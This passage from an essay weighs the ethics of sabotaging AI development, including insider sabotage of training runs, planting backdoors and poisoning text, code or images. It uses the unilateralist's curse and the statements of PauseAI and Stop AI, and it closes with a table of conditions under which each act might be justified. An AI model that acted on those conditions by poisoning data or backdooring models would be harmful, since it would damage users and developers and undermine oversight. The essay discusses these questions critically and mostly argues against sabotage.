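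Sabotage may also weaken careful developers while others continue. Insiders can only sabotage their own employer, and people who worry about safety probably prefer to work for companies that seem to share their concerns, so a setback there could help a less cautious competitor. Someone who thinks every leading company is reckless will be less troubled by this, particularly if the leader sets the pace for the rest. That position is reasonable if competitors are far behind, but if they are only a few months behind, the public gets a short delay and possibly a worse company in the lead.

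The last objection is that sabotage could make companies trust other safety researchers less. A company that found that a safety researcher had sabotaged a model might restrict the access of others, who need to examine models closely to find their faults. An opponent of AI might answer that safety researchers have achieved too little to be worth protecting. Nobody can measure this loss of trust, because there is no confirmed case of ideological sabotage by an insider. But *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes a similar effect among activists. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. She then had to answer questions about the suspect, who had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server but had no role in the group.

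### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises even when everybody means well. Suppose several people can each take an action that would do more harm than good, and each judges separately whether it is worthwhile. If even one of them wrongly thinks it is, the action goes ahead, so the most optimistic person in effect decides for everyone.

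If each of N people has a chance p of making this mistake, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one person makes it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Imagine an AI company where 200 employees could damage an important training run. Sabotage would in fact be harmful, and each employee has a 1 per cent chance of concluding the opposite. Then

P = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

If each employee is 99 per cent likely to judge correctly that sabotage is wrong, the chance that at least one will think it is right is about 18 per cent among 20 employees and 87 per cent among 200. The real risk of sabotage would be lower, because most people who reached this conclusion would not act on it. Colleagues also read the same arguments, so their mistakes are not independent.

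The unilateralist's curse is a strong argument against sabotage by a lone insider, or by one person who could plant a backdoor. It matters less for a mass campaign, which fails unless thousands of people agree to join. Those people are not a representative sample of the public, but one person's misjudgement isn't enough to make the sabotage succeed.

Saboteurs can reply that AI development may suffer from the same curse, because if building a more powerful model is a mistake, it takes only one overconfident company to make it. Bostrom and colleagues give a similar example in which 20 countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the air, and one goes ahead although the other 19 decide against it. They also apply the curse to people who can spoil something that others want, and they warn of a damaging tug-of-war between people who disagree. An overconfident developer and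 an overconfident saboteur could end up in such a conflict. A shared rule about which models companies may train would deal with both the developer and the saboteur.

The paper offers several remedies for someone in this position. They can share their reasoning with others, consider why everyone else with the same information has held back, or follow the law or a vote. If a real vote is impossible, they can imagine one. An engineer who imagined a vote among colleagues would almost certainly lose. She might object that the company hired people willing to build AI, and that everyone the technology affects should have a say. Bostrom and colleagues take that objection seriously. But even if most of the public wants a pause, as PauseAI believes, they may not want someone to secretly damage products they use.

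Bostrom and colleagues accept that following the majority has its own dangers. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply, adds Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, and argues that loyalty, conformity and fear of punishment already hold people back too much. Those pressures would restrain AI engineers as well. However, Ellsberg gave the public information and let people draw their own conclusions, while a secret saboteur makes the decision for them. The cases of Schindler and Tubman differ from sabotage too, because the people they rescued were clearly in danger.

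### What campaigners say

The main groups that want to halt AI have repeatedly condemned violence, but their statements after the incidents of 2025 and 2026 do not mention data poisoning. After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, PauseAI condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" and said it existed to give frightened people a peaceful and democratic way to act. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* calls such attacks "morally wrong", and its *Protesters Code of Conduct* adds the practical reason that violence is "the quickest way to undermine our message".

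PauseAI US, a separate organisation, also requires its volunteers to sign an agreement to obey the law, according to a statement reproduced with WIRED's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices*. The agreement rules out insider sabotage, but it is unclear whether it also rules out poisoning one's own website, because the law on that is uncertain. The same statement, however, describes the group's mission as delivering "a moral message, never a threat".

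Stop AI is willing to break the law openly. Its founders had been involved in PauseAI, but Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), an organiser wrote that the group would peacefully block an entrance and refuse to work with activists who had other plans. A sit-in like this comes much closer to meeting Rawls's conditions than secret poisoning does, because the protesters show their faces and risk arrest.

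In November 2025, Stop AI expelled one of its founders, saying that he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* reports that he had argued almost any action was justified because OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth". Most people who share his fear have not drawn that conclusion, though critics blame such cases on campaigners' frightening predictions. He reached his conclusion by ignoring whether an act would work and whom it would hurt.

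*You can't trust violence*, an essay by an advocate of halting AI, argues that terrorism would discredit the movement, justify a crackdown on dissent and make international cooperation harder. It also discusses a 2023 *Time* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known advocate of a halt, called on governments to enforce limits on AI, by force if necessary. That is very different from encouraging private attacks. The essay counts attacks on property as violence, and says that Stop AI does too, but only if they involve force. Arson clearly meets that definition but poisoning a dataset probably doesn't, so a campaigner could reject all violence and still have no settled view on poisoning.

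### What each verdict depends on

PauseAI and Poison Fountain both believe that AI endangers humanity. PauseAI thinks an organised public can still get governments to act, while Poison Fountain's members think the technology has already spread too far for that. Much of their disagreement is about such factual questions, as is much of the wider disagreement about whether sabotage is justified.

| Verdict | What would have to be true |
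|---|---|
| Artists may poison their own pictures | Developers take pictures without permission, refusals do not stop them, and users suffer only minor errors |
| Opponents may poison text and code to damage AI in general | Catastrophe is likely and close, lawful pressure will come too late, and poisoning reduces the danger by more than it harms users |
| Opponents should not poison text and code | The poison has too little effect to slow developers, or harms users and small projects first |
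| An insider may sabotage a model as a last resort | The insider is right about an imminent danger, nobody with authority will act, and competitors will not simply take over |
| An insider should report the danger or resign | Someone else can still prevent the harm, or well-meaning insiders often misjudge it |

Some of these facts could change quickly. If governments began licensing large training runs and refused the dangerous ones, it would be very hard to call sabotage a last resort. If an engineer had proof that a model was about to cause deaths, and both the company and the authorities had ignored it, many opponents of sabotage would find it hard to condemn the engineer for stopping the run.
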